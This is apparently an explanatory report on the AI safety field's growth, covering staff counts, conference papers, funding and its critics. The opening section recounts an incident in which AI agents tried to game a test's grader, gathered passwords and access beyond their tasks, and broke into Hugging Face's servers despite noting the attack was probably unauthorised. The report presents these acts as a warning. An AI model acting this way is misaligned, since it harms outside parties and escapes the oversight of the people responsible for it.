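The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents had already worked out the hidden text from code on the internet, but they kept searching because they had read that the grader would check how they found it. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

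OpenAI classes the behaviour as reward hacking, which *Concrete Problems* illustrated with a robot that switches off its vision. Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group. This resembles what Bostrom predicted in his second premise, that systems with very different goals will tend to gather the same resources.

The circumstances limit what one can infer. The tasks called for hacking, OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards for the test, and earlier training had reinforced similar cheating. Models trained differently might have given up. The agents were also looking for answers to an exam, not pursuing a lasting plan to take power. But nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then continued.

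The people in charge were slow to understand what was happening. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the messages and internet use in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board. When Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after the break-in was over. Wiener had warned in 1960 that human criticism of a fast machine might come too late in this way.

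OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It says it delayed some training of its most advanced models and is spending more computing power on monitoring their reasoning. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the incident separately. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one. Her suggestion that it might be the last is a forecast, which the investigation could not establish. Still, sceptics can no longer say that AI systems act against their developers' intentions only in thought experiments.

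### Safety jobs at the companies

Both groups of outside investigators grew out of a wave of new organisations around 2021. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, left OpenAI in this period and founded their own organisations. Amodei started Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. Redwood Research seems to have begun in 2019 but expanded in 2021, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

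Anthropic's founders wanted to study the safety of the most capable models and thought they had to build such models to do so. The company therefore sells its own models, called Claude, in competition with OpenAI. Its researchers can examine a new system before anyone outside has seen it, which no charity or university could offer. The arrangement also ties their work to a company that has to keep up with its rivals.

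OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control superintelligent AI, and OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI conceded that learning from human feedback would not be enough for such systems.

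The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on a very large scale. To train it on work that people find hard to judge, they would use other AI systems to help with the judging. The team would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the network. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect them. Most of this was possible only because suitable models now existed, and OpenAI said that researchers could use "today's models" to study many of the problems.

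OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit. It called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and told successful researchers who had never worked on it that this was the time to switch. A leading company was now offering them jobs for the skills they already had, whereas eight years earlier such researchers had needed an interest in philosophy to see why the subject was relevant to them.

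The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to the promised share and that the company's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant a fifth of the computing power every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end.

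Kahn's sources were anonymous because some feared for their jobs and others feared losing company shares if they criticised OpenAI. The company did not respond to him. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the shortage is well supported, though its cause is less clear. Most sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. One said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

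According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), however, OpenAI said it would integrate the work more deeply into its research teams, a process that had begun weeks earlier. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also wrote that safety work should rely heavily on testing the models under development. Later that month, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee led by Altman, Fortune (2024) reported. The view that safety work belongs in every team is defensible, but this arrangement makes the work harder for outsiders to count or hold to a budget.

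More researchers left over the summer. The departures Fortune (2024) listed in August included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jeffrey Wu, who had both worked on InstructGPT. Leike had helped to develop learning from human preferences at DeepMind before leading alignment work at OpenAI, and he joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. By 2024, a prominent safety researcher who fell out with one frontier laboratory could take the same work to another, though a junior colleague with no reputation had less of this protection. People deciding whether to apply for safety posts also have to consider whether they could change what a laboratory does.

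### Governments join in

Governments had shown some interest in AI before ChatGPT. The Obama administration studied it in 2016, for example, but set up no body to test it. In 2023 the British government created a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute later that year. In November Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. The American government announced its own AI Safety Institute at about the same time.

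The institutes gave researchers a public employer that needed people who understood frontier models. In November 2024 the two institutes published the results of a joint test they had run on a new version of Claude before its release. The work was close to what safety researchers at the laboratories did, but the testers did not work for the company selling the model. They still depended on that company for access, because it had agreed to the test voluntarily.

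Both institutes have since changed their names. In February 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute. The government said it would focus on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It was told to develop voluntary standards, test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

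After these changes, researchers who tested whether a model could help build a weapon could continue under the new name in either country, but those who wanted to study discrimination had less reason to apply. The institutes moved away from Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wide definition of AI safety, which covers any harm from AI, and towards the dangers that the frontier companies' own frameworks cover. The American institute was also given the task of promoting its country's industry, which neither definition would include.

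### Was it the technology or the money?

Donations, rather than more capable AI systems, might explain the field's growth, since much of the money came before those systems. The table lists events from *Timeline of AI safety* alongside the AI systems of the same years.

| Year | Money and organisations | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI | A simulated robot learns backflips from human comparisons |
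| 2018 | Open Philanthropy introduces annual fellowships for AI researchers | The first GPT model |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy gives $55 million to a new policy centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology | GPT-2 |
| 2020 | AI Safety Support, which helps people enter the field, opens | GPT-3 |
| 2021 | Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center start; Jaan Tallinn's yearly giving reaches $15–20 million | Codex, which writes computer code |
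| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund enters the field and collapses in November | InstructGPT; ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | Britain and the United States set up institutes | GPT-4 |

Training programmes also predate ChatGPT. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, began a year earlier, in late 2021. ChatGPT therefore did not create the field, but AI progress in general may still have played a larger role, because deep learning had been advancing since 2012 and GPT-3 was two years old when ChatGPT appeared.

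The two explanations are also connected. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn paid for safety research because they expected AI to become powerful, and each new model gave them more reason to expect it. Some donor money also went to the people building the models. The $30 million for OpenAI came from a donor worried about AI, and the team behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, led a large investment in Anthropic in 2022. Some of the growth that seems to come from better technology may therefore be due to donors, and vice versa.

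Cryptocurrency prices can partly separate the effect of funding from the effect of more capable AI, since they rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with AI. Newly rich holders gave to MIRI in 2017, and a rise in the price of Ethereum helped to increase Tallinn's giving in 2021. Then FTX collapsed in November 2022, which ended its grant-making fund. If money had been the main constraint, one would expect the field to have slowed down in 2023. Yet the main rise in papers came in 2023 and 2024, which suggests that something else offset the loss. The test is imperfect because ChatGPT appeared in the same month as the collapse, other large donors kept giving, and the frontier laboratories were hiring with money from investors and customers.

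The rise in papers is also hard to interpret. A doctoral student who started in 2018 with one of the new fellowships might not have published her main results until 2023, and a count of papers would place her work in the ChatGPT period. Other papers may have come from language-model researchers whose existing work now fitted the looser meaning of "alignment", rather than from newcomers.

The Singularity Institute had wealthy backers in the 2000s, but two decades after its founding, Burden and colleagues counted only hundreds of people working on existential safety. Donors alone had not produced a large field while there was little to experiment on, although they also gave much less in those early years. No comparable field has had capable models to study but no donors who cared about the danger, so nobody can observe how many people the models alone would have attracted.

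The evidence that more capable AI drove the field's growth is strongest for governments. Neither Britain nor the United States had a government AI safety institute before ChatGPT, and both had one within about a year of its release. Donors probably influenced what the institutes did, since they had spent years paying for policy research and for training people who could advise ministers. But that money had been available since at least 2019 without leading to an institute. The break-in at Hugging Face came too late to explain any of the growth up to 2025, and the people it may persuade to enter the field have hardly had time to apply.

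## How large is the field, and how fast has it grown?

By one estimate, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025. In 2026, about one in twelve papers at two of the main machine-learning conferences were on AI safety, but most had no visible link to the organisations that safety headcounts cover. Counts that also include fairness and explainable AI reach tens of thousands of articles.

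### Counting people

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 300 people working full-time on technical research and 100 on other work, such as policy and advocacy. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts these figures at about 600 and 500.

McAleese listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess". The largest technical entry is the British AI Security Institute, with 50 full-time equivalents (FTEs). Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 243 of the 604 technical FTEs still active in 2025, so much of the recent growth came from new employers.

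A curve fitted to the technical list gives growth of 21 per cent a year in FTEs and 24 per cent in organisations. For non-technical work, McAleese reports about 30 per cent a year, but he fitted a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year and so has no constant percentage rate. He also assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. His estimates therefore give Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010, and the whole field about 50 in 2015. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. Overestimating the field's early size makes its later growth look slower than it was.

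Comparing his 2022 and 2025 totals instead gives technical growth of 26 per cent a year. Some of that growth reflects better counting, because the new list includes more organisations. On the new list, the organisations founded by 2022 have 386 FTEs in total, and using that figure as the 2022 starting point gives growth of only 16 per cent a year. This rate is probably too low, because it counts the 2025 staff of companies like Anthropic as if they had all been there in 2022. The true rate for organisations of this kind is likely to be between the two.

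The list gives Anthropic 40 technical safety FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. Their total of 85 is slightly more than the 81 at the British institute and METR combined. One reader found the company figures surprisingly small, and another put Google DeepMind's team above 40. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full time on safety or interpretability and might have missed recent growth. His count would probably leave out an engineer who splits her week evenly between making Claude refuse dangerous requests and making it more useful.

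University researchers are even easier to miss. The list includes some academic groups, such as David Bau's interpretability group with 12 FTEs, but a professor with two students on a safety project rarely runs anything that looks like a safety organisation. In the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that headcount had grown faster in universities than in new organisations close to effective altruism.

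Another reader used the changes in McAleese's historical figures to estimate how many people his current count misses. His older estimate for 2016 was fewer than 50 technical researchers, and his new one is more than 100. If each update finds people who had already been there for years, the reader argued, the true number may be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current count, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. But part of the change arises because McAleese now assumes that each organisation has stayed the same size, whereas his older model had each one start with one person and grow steadily. The reader's correction is therefore probably too large for the organisations McAleese tracks, though it cannot account for academics who never appear in any version of the list.

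The non-technical total overcounts in some places and undercounts in others. It includes the AI Now Institute, which many people would class as AI ethics, and it lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind but not Anthropic. McAleese also cites growth in the number of researchers with the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar, from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. But researchers choose their own tags, so some may have already been doing similar work under another description.

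The field is small even after generous corrections to the count. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated company staffing and suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The 2025 count may already be out of date, because 2,000 to 2,500 people may complete research fellowships in 2026.

One of McAleese's readers used other data to argue that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If so, the staff of safety organisations were becoming a smaller part of AI research. Conference papers suggest instead that safety's share was growing.

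### Counting papers

The 2026 project *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class concerns frontier AI and misalignment, and is narrower than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception because a study of a discriminatory hiring tool would go under ethics and fairness.

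| Year | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place, but they already include more safety papers than all three conferences accepted in 2025. The omission should not distort the share much, because safety papers have made up a similar share at all three. Silva and Oduro's count across ten venues shows a comparable rise, from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent.

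The conferences also grew, but this explains only a small part of the increase. They accepted 6,619 papers in 2023 and 12,249 in 2025, an increase by a factor of 1.85. If safety had kept its 2023 share, there would have been about 187 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744. Larger conferences therefore account for 86 of the 643 additional safety papers, or about 13 per cent, and the rest came from safety's share growing fourfold.

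Interpretability is the largest subject, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training, which includes methods like learning from human feedback, has 457. Adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them, has 298, and red-teaming has 286. These four subjects make up 73 per cent of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

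Some subjects that safety organisations often discuss hardly appear among the papers. Only nine papers are about control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. Five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. The numbers are low partly because the project assigns each paper only one subject, so a paper that builds a misbehaving model to study deception could count under deception. The project also does not cover preprints, workshop papers, reports or blog posts.

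The project also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers it could retrieve from 2026. Nine papers are too few for a reliable proportion. The 2026 result is more reliable, and about 800 of those papers had no visible connection to anyone on the list. The project estimates that it missed around 10 per cent of affiliations, but correcting for that would add fewer than 20 papers to the 150.

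The MATS fellowship led 48 of the papers, more than any other organisation on the list. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, led 46 and Google DeepMind led 42. The companies look more important if one counts every paper with at least one of their researchers as an author, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most frequently named philanthropic funder in 10.

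This helps explain why papers have grown so much faster than staff. The number of safety papers almost tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, while staff at the technical organisations in McAleese's count probably grew by about a fifth or a quarter each year. Most of the extra papers came from people outside those organisations. The conference project measures how far the subject has spread into the rest of machine learning, beyond the community of specialists McAleese counts.

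The project has weaknesses besides its choice of venues. The line between safety and the neighbouring classes is unclear, and the classifier works from abstracts. The team publishes the model's reasoning for every paper, so readers can check individual cases, but its post gives no error rate. The team also warns that some papers are only vaguely connected to realistic dangers. Scoring papers for relevance to existential risk would have helped, but the team found that language models did this badly and that even people sometimes disagreed.

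### Is it old work under a new name?

Some of the growth could come from researchers relabeling their existing work as safety research. Older studies show how much ordinary research can fit under that label.

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three academic databases for papers published up to 2019. Their search covered value alignment and reward hacking, but also privacy, fairness, explainability, AI ethics and AI policy. They adjusted their search terms until about 90 per cent of a sample of the results were relevant. They found a significant increase in research since 2015, with explainability and interpretability contributing most. The journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and 929 papers had "fuzzy systems" as a keyword, an older technique that has little to do with fears about superintelligence. Reward hacking and the problem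 of interrupting an AI system are related to those fears, but they attracted little work.

In the same period the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the policy centre that Open Philanthropy had funded in 2019, built a map of science by grouping publications that cite one another closely into clusters. CSET looked for clusters about robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its objective instead of receiving it from a programmer. Using citations makes it harder for an author to be counted as part of the field by changing a few words in an abstract. But a study of how to fool an image classifier still belongs to the robustness cluster even if its author has never thought about AI safety.

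Organizers of safety events also defined the field broadly when they chose papers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), the workshop accepted 35 papers, only 5 of which were about long-term safety or value alignment. The report also includes a warning that, although near-term and long-term problems are often similar, a solution to one may not work for the other. For instance, a method that prevents stickers on road signs from causing a classifier to misread them may not help with a model that hides its aims.

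The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, has continued this kind of broad counting. Its *How we define AI safety tools* explains that ETO had to write its own definition of AI safety research because no authoritative one existed. The notable research clusters in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (an attacker's tampering with the data used to train a model). ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. Annual output rose by 312 per cent over those years but still made up only about 2 per cent of AI research.

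The broad and narrow counts differ most clearly in the United States. ETO's *AI safety* page shows American output rising by only 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while Chinese output rose by 365 per cent and Indian output by 1,481 per cent. Over the same five years, the narrower conference count rose from 9 papers to 370. American researchers write a large proportion of the papers at these conferences, so their narrow output must have grown much faster than their broad output.

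Relabelling would produce this pattern. Suppose that in 2019 a laboratory studied why image classifiers fail, and in 2024 it studied much the same question about language models but used the word "misaligned" in its abstracts. ETO would count the laboratory in both years, while the conference project might count it only in 2024. The pattern would look the same if the laboratory had switched to studying whether models deceive their testers. The two counts also use different sources and classifiers, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

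Adversarial robustness, the most obvious candidate for relabelling, makes up only 13 per cent of the papers in the conference project. About nine-tenths of the project's papers date from 2024 or later, so the totals for each subject mostly reflect the recent growth. Even if all the robustness papers were old work under a new name, most of that growth would remain.

Interpretability is harder to judge because it is closely related to an older field, explainable AI, which the project classifies separately. Two papers with similar methods could be classified differently because one abstract mentions a doctor who needs to understand a diagnosis and the other mentions a model with hidden goals. If researchers have moved from the first kind of introduction to the second, the safety count will have risen even if their experiments have not changed. Interpretability makes up 28 per cent of all safety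 papers, so such a shift could have raised the count considerably.

Most of the papers on alignment training are probably new work, since the method that produced InstructGPT became standard for language models only after 2022. It is unclear whether they are safety research, because the term "alignment" may have widened to include work such as making a chatbot's answers more pleasing.

Researchers appear to cite safety as a reason for work they might have done anyway. *You should go to ML conferences*, an essay encouraging safety researchers to attend, reports that safety concerns are part of the motivation for "hundreds of papers". Its author judged about a third of the best-paper award winners at one ICML conference to be relevant to safety or alignment. Neither observation shows what the researchers would have studied if safety had been unfashionable. One test would be to remove the sentences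 about motivation from a sample of abstracts and classify them again. Any papers no longer classified as safety research would have been included because of their wording.

Relabelling can also hide safety work. A search for "safety" may miss a researcher who now calls her subject "AI security". The conference project avoids part of this problem by reading whole abstracts instead of matching keywords.

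On this evidence, renamed robustness research explains little of the growth in conference papers. Renamed interpretability research and the looser meaning of "alignment" could explain more, perhaps a large part. Some of the growth clearly comes from new subjects. Dangerous-capability tests, scheming and deception, and monitoring hardly appeared at these conferences in the early years, but together they account for only 142 papers, about 6 per cent of the total.

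### Counting money

Funding has recently grown faster than the number of people in the field. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving was on track to exceed $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

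The 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. They also include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that will do alignment research. The organisations will spend much of this money after 2026, so the amount committed that year is not the same as the year's spending.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, covers the other main funders. These are its estimates as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

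| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |
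| Sum | 566 | 1,852 |

The 2025 total is probably somewhat high. Manifund reached $409 million for Coefficient Giving by adding up two public lists of grants, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million, which may leave out some of its AI policy work, would lower the total to about $508 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) confirms that its round totalled $34.92 million, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) finds that only about $29 million of this went to AI. Half a billion dollars is therefore a reasonable estimate for philanthropic funding in 2025, and Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 per cent of it.

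The 2026 column is less reliable because much of it consists of plans. Longview's $200 million comes from a target in hiring materials that it has since taken down. Macroscopic intends to give "up to" $100 million across all its causes, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also includes biological defences and the effect of AI on young people. By November it had not published a list of recipients. Some money is also counted twice, for example when one funder gives to another that passes it on. The 2026 total is therefore probably well over $1 billion but below the $1.85 billion in the table. Even $1 billion would be about twice the 2025 total.

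The table covers philanthropy and leaves out what frontier companies spend on their own safety researchers and what governments spend on their institutes. Some projects combine several kinds of funder. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme for alignment research with £27 million from governments, companies and foundations. Schmidt Sciences is one of its backers, so adding the £27 million to the table would count some money twice.

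## What kind of community is it, and what do its critics say?

Most safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences now come from people with no visible tie to the field's dedicated organisations. The specialists at those organisations are a much smaller group who read the same websites, apply to the same donors and tend to know one another. Critics of "the AI safety community" usually mean this group.

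### How the specialists make and pass on knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this group in *Building the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* (2023), using "epistemic community" to mean people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Silva and Oduro's summary, its members work on subjects as different as interpretability and governance but are united by a commitment to preventing catastrophe, along with common methods and overlapping funders.

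Ahmed and colleagues look at four channels through which the group develops and spreads its ideas. The first is online community-building, which includes career advice and discussion forums. They imagine a computer science student who worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads books like *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job at a company that trains language models. The people she meets at each step make the next one seem sensible.

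Forecasts also influence what people work on. A prediction that AI will match human researchers within five years gives readers a reason to drop any project that would take ten. Research papers turn the community's worries into problems that other people can work on. Prize competitions pay for answers to questions the organisers have chosen, so an outsider who wants to win has to start from the organisers' assumptions.

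The channels reinforce one another. A forecast posted on a forum can change the advice that students get, and some of those students later assume the forecast in their own papers. Established sciences also teach newcomers what to worry about, so the process deserves criticism only if mistaken ideas can circulate without reaching anyone who has a reason to doubt them.

### A few donors

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70 per cent of the field's philanthropic money in 2025. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says it dominates because American federal agencies have little interest in alignment research and because effective altruists took up the subject before other donors did. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.

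METR is one of Transformer's examples of how closely the organisations are connected. Its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier laboratories, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the career adviser 80,000 Hours. It began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts of interest in good faith.

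Dependence on one donor can harm the field even when everyone is honest. If a grant-maker misjudges a line of research, the applicants it rejects have few other places to go. Applicants also have a reason to propose what they think it already likes. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. The researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a similar point as a joke: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

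Interpretability is the largest subject among safety papers at the main conferences. But most recent safety papers there have no visible link to a safety organisation or funder, so the donors probably did not pay for the whole surge. They may have started a trend that others followed without their funding.

Funding may be becoming less concentrated. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving's share would fall to a little over half in 2026, though many of the figures behind that estimate are only plans.

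### Publishing on forums

Many specialists publish first on the forum LessWrong, and some publish mainly there. The usual reason is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may resent even the time it takes to write a paper.

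Peer review in machine learning also works poorly. Reviewing is compulsory, difficult and unpaid, and enough reviewers have used ChatGPT to do it for them that the ICML conference has publicly condemned the practice. Most machine-learning researchers now post preprints before review, and many of their colleagues have read the important papers by the time the conference meets. Safety researchers who skip the conference go one step further than other machine-learning researchers.

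On a forum, an author can get detailed criticism from well-informed readers within a day, but is less likely to hear from someone who finds the whole approach misguided. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits authors only after they have earned "significant trust" from existing members. They can earn it by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough, so even a widely published professor might have to earn that trust from scratch.

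The machine-learning researcher David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues. In 2023 he reported three typical answers: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write a machine-learning paper, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Only the last relates to urgency, and the first is close to what the critics allege.

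Researchers at frontier companies face a different filter, their employers' review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said that most of their comments concerned appearances rather than scientific merit, and that people stopped starting projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. Another source, a former researcher there, said that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Both sources are anonymous, but if they are right, the company's published research will understate the risks its staff have found, whereas critics usually accuse the field of overstating risks.

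### Insularity and the case for speed

Transformer argues that a small, homogeneous group is doing much of society's preparation for powerful AI, and that the group's ideas get too little scrutiny. Its members are concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often friends, housemates or partners. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods.

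A more serious worry concerns evidence. Some of the field's best-known findings are about "scheming", in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare this work with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes, when scientists read too much into what the animals did. They say that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed that superhuman AI was near. Such people may see scheming where a sceptic would see a confused model completing a story. These critics take scheming seriously and want better experiments on it.

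There is a good defence of the closed circle, at least for the years when it formed. Until recently most academics thought the subject "very fringe", as Krueger puts it, so the people who cared about it had to find money and colleagues elsewhere. Universities also cannot afford to train frontier models. Familiarity saves time too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, said that a stranger's application required a lot of checking that he could skip for someone he knew. Saving that time is valuable if the next few years matter as much as these researchers think.

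But the argument from urgency holds only if the group is working on the right things. A team that is wrong about how models behave gains nothing by working faster, and the checking that Altair skips is also how a group finds people who think differently. The defence has also weakened over time. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, so outside critics are much easier to find than they were in 2014.

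The break-in at Hugging Face is useful for judging both sides. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI explained it, so nobody had to interpret a model's ambiguous remarks to establish that the agents had entered its servers. What the agents were trying to do is a matter of interpretation, and the two outside groups that investigated, METR and Redwood Research, both belong to the small circle that Transformer describes. That doesn't show they were wrong, but a sceptic would have had trouble finding an investigator with the necessary skills and no stake in the subject.

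### Intellectual roots

*The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, is a more hostile critique, which Silva and Oduro summarise and endorse. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was an early form of transhumanism, singularitarians look forward to runaway machine intelligence, and cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Longtermism is the view that influencing the far future is a leading moral priority.

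Gebru and Torres trace these movements to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They argue that the movements inherited a belief in ranking minds by intelligence, and that most of their followers dream of a mind far above the human level. But a technology that could create utopia could also destroy everyone. They say fear of that outcome has not stopped members from building such systems and has made them want to build them first. Anthropic's founders fit this part of the description, because they thought they had to build frontier models to study their safety.

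Silva and Oduro also argue that if you add up well-being across all the people who might ever live, extinction outweighs almost anything that happens to one group. They cite Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked in 2023 about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once everyone is extinct, the other issues will no longer matter.

The history is relevant to how the field chose its priorities, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction and planning, and it does not depend on ranking people. Norbert Wiener came to a similar worry in 1960 by thinking about bottle factories and war games. People can also oppose extinction without caring about trillions of future people, since it would kill everyone alive now, including the groups whose interests Silva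 and Oduro defend.

The association with eugenics is partly current, however. Transformer notes that LessWrong still hosts posts about "techno-eugenics" alongside its alignment research. A Black student deciding whether she would be welcome there could reasonably care about that, whatever she thinks of Bostrom's premises. But the criticism applies to fewer people than the critics suggest. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe oversimplified stories that each side tells about the other, including the idea that all safety researchers are committed longtermists. They also warn against attributing malicious intent to the field's founders.

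Tegmark's answer is true, but it settles what to work on only if extinction is likely enough and work on one problem takes resources from the other. Critics of the field believe the two problems do compete for resources. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, calls this the distraction argument: money, talent and attention go to speculative risks, while justice for people AI already harms is delayed.

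On published research, Silva and Oduro's own figures give this argument little support. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers at ten conferences rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, overtaking ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the total. Ethics might still have grown faster without safety research, and paper counts are a poor guide to political attention. The British government, for example, explicitly told its renamed institute to leave bias aside.

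### A definition that keeps people out

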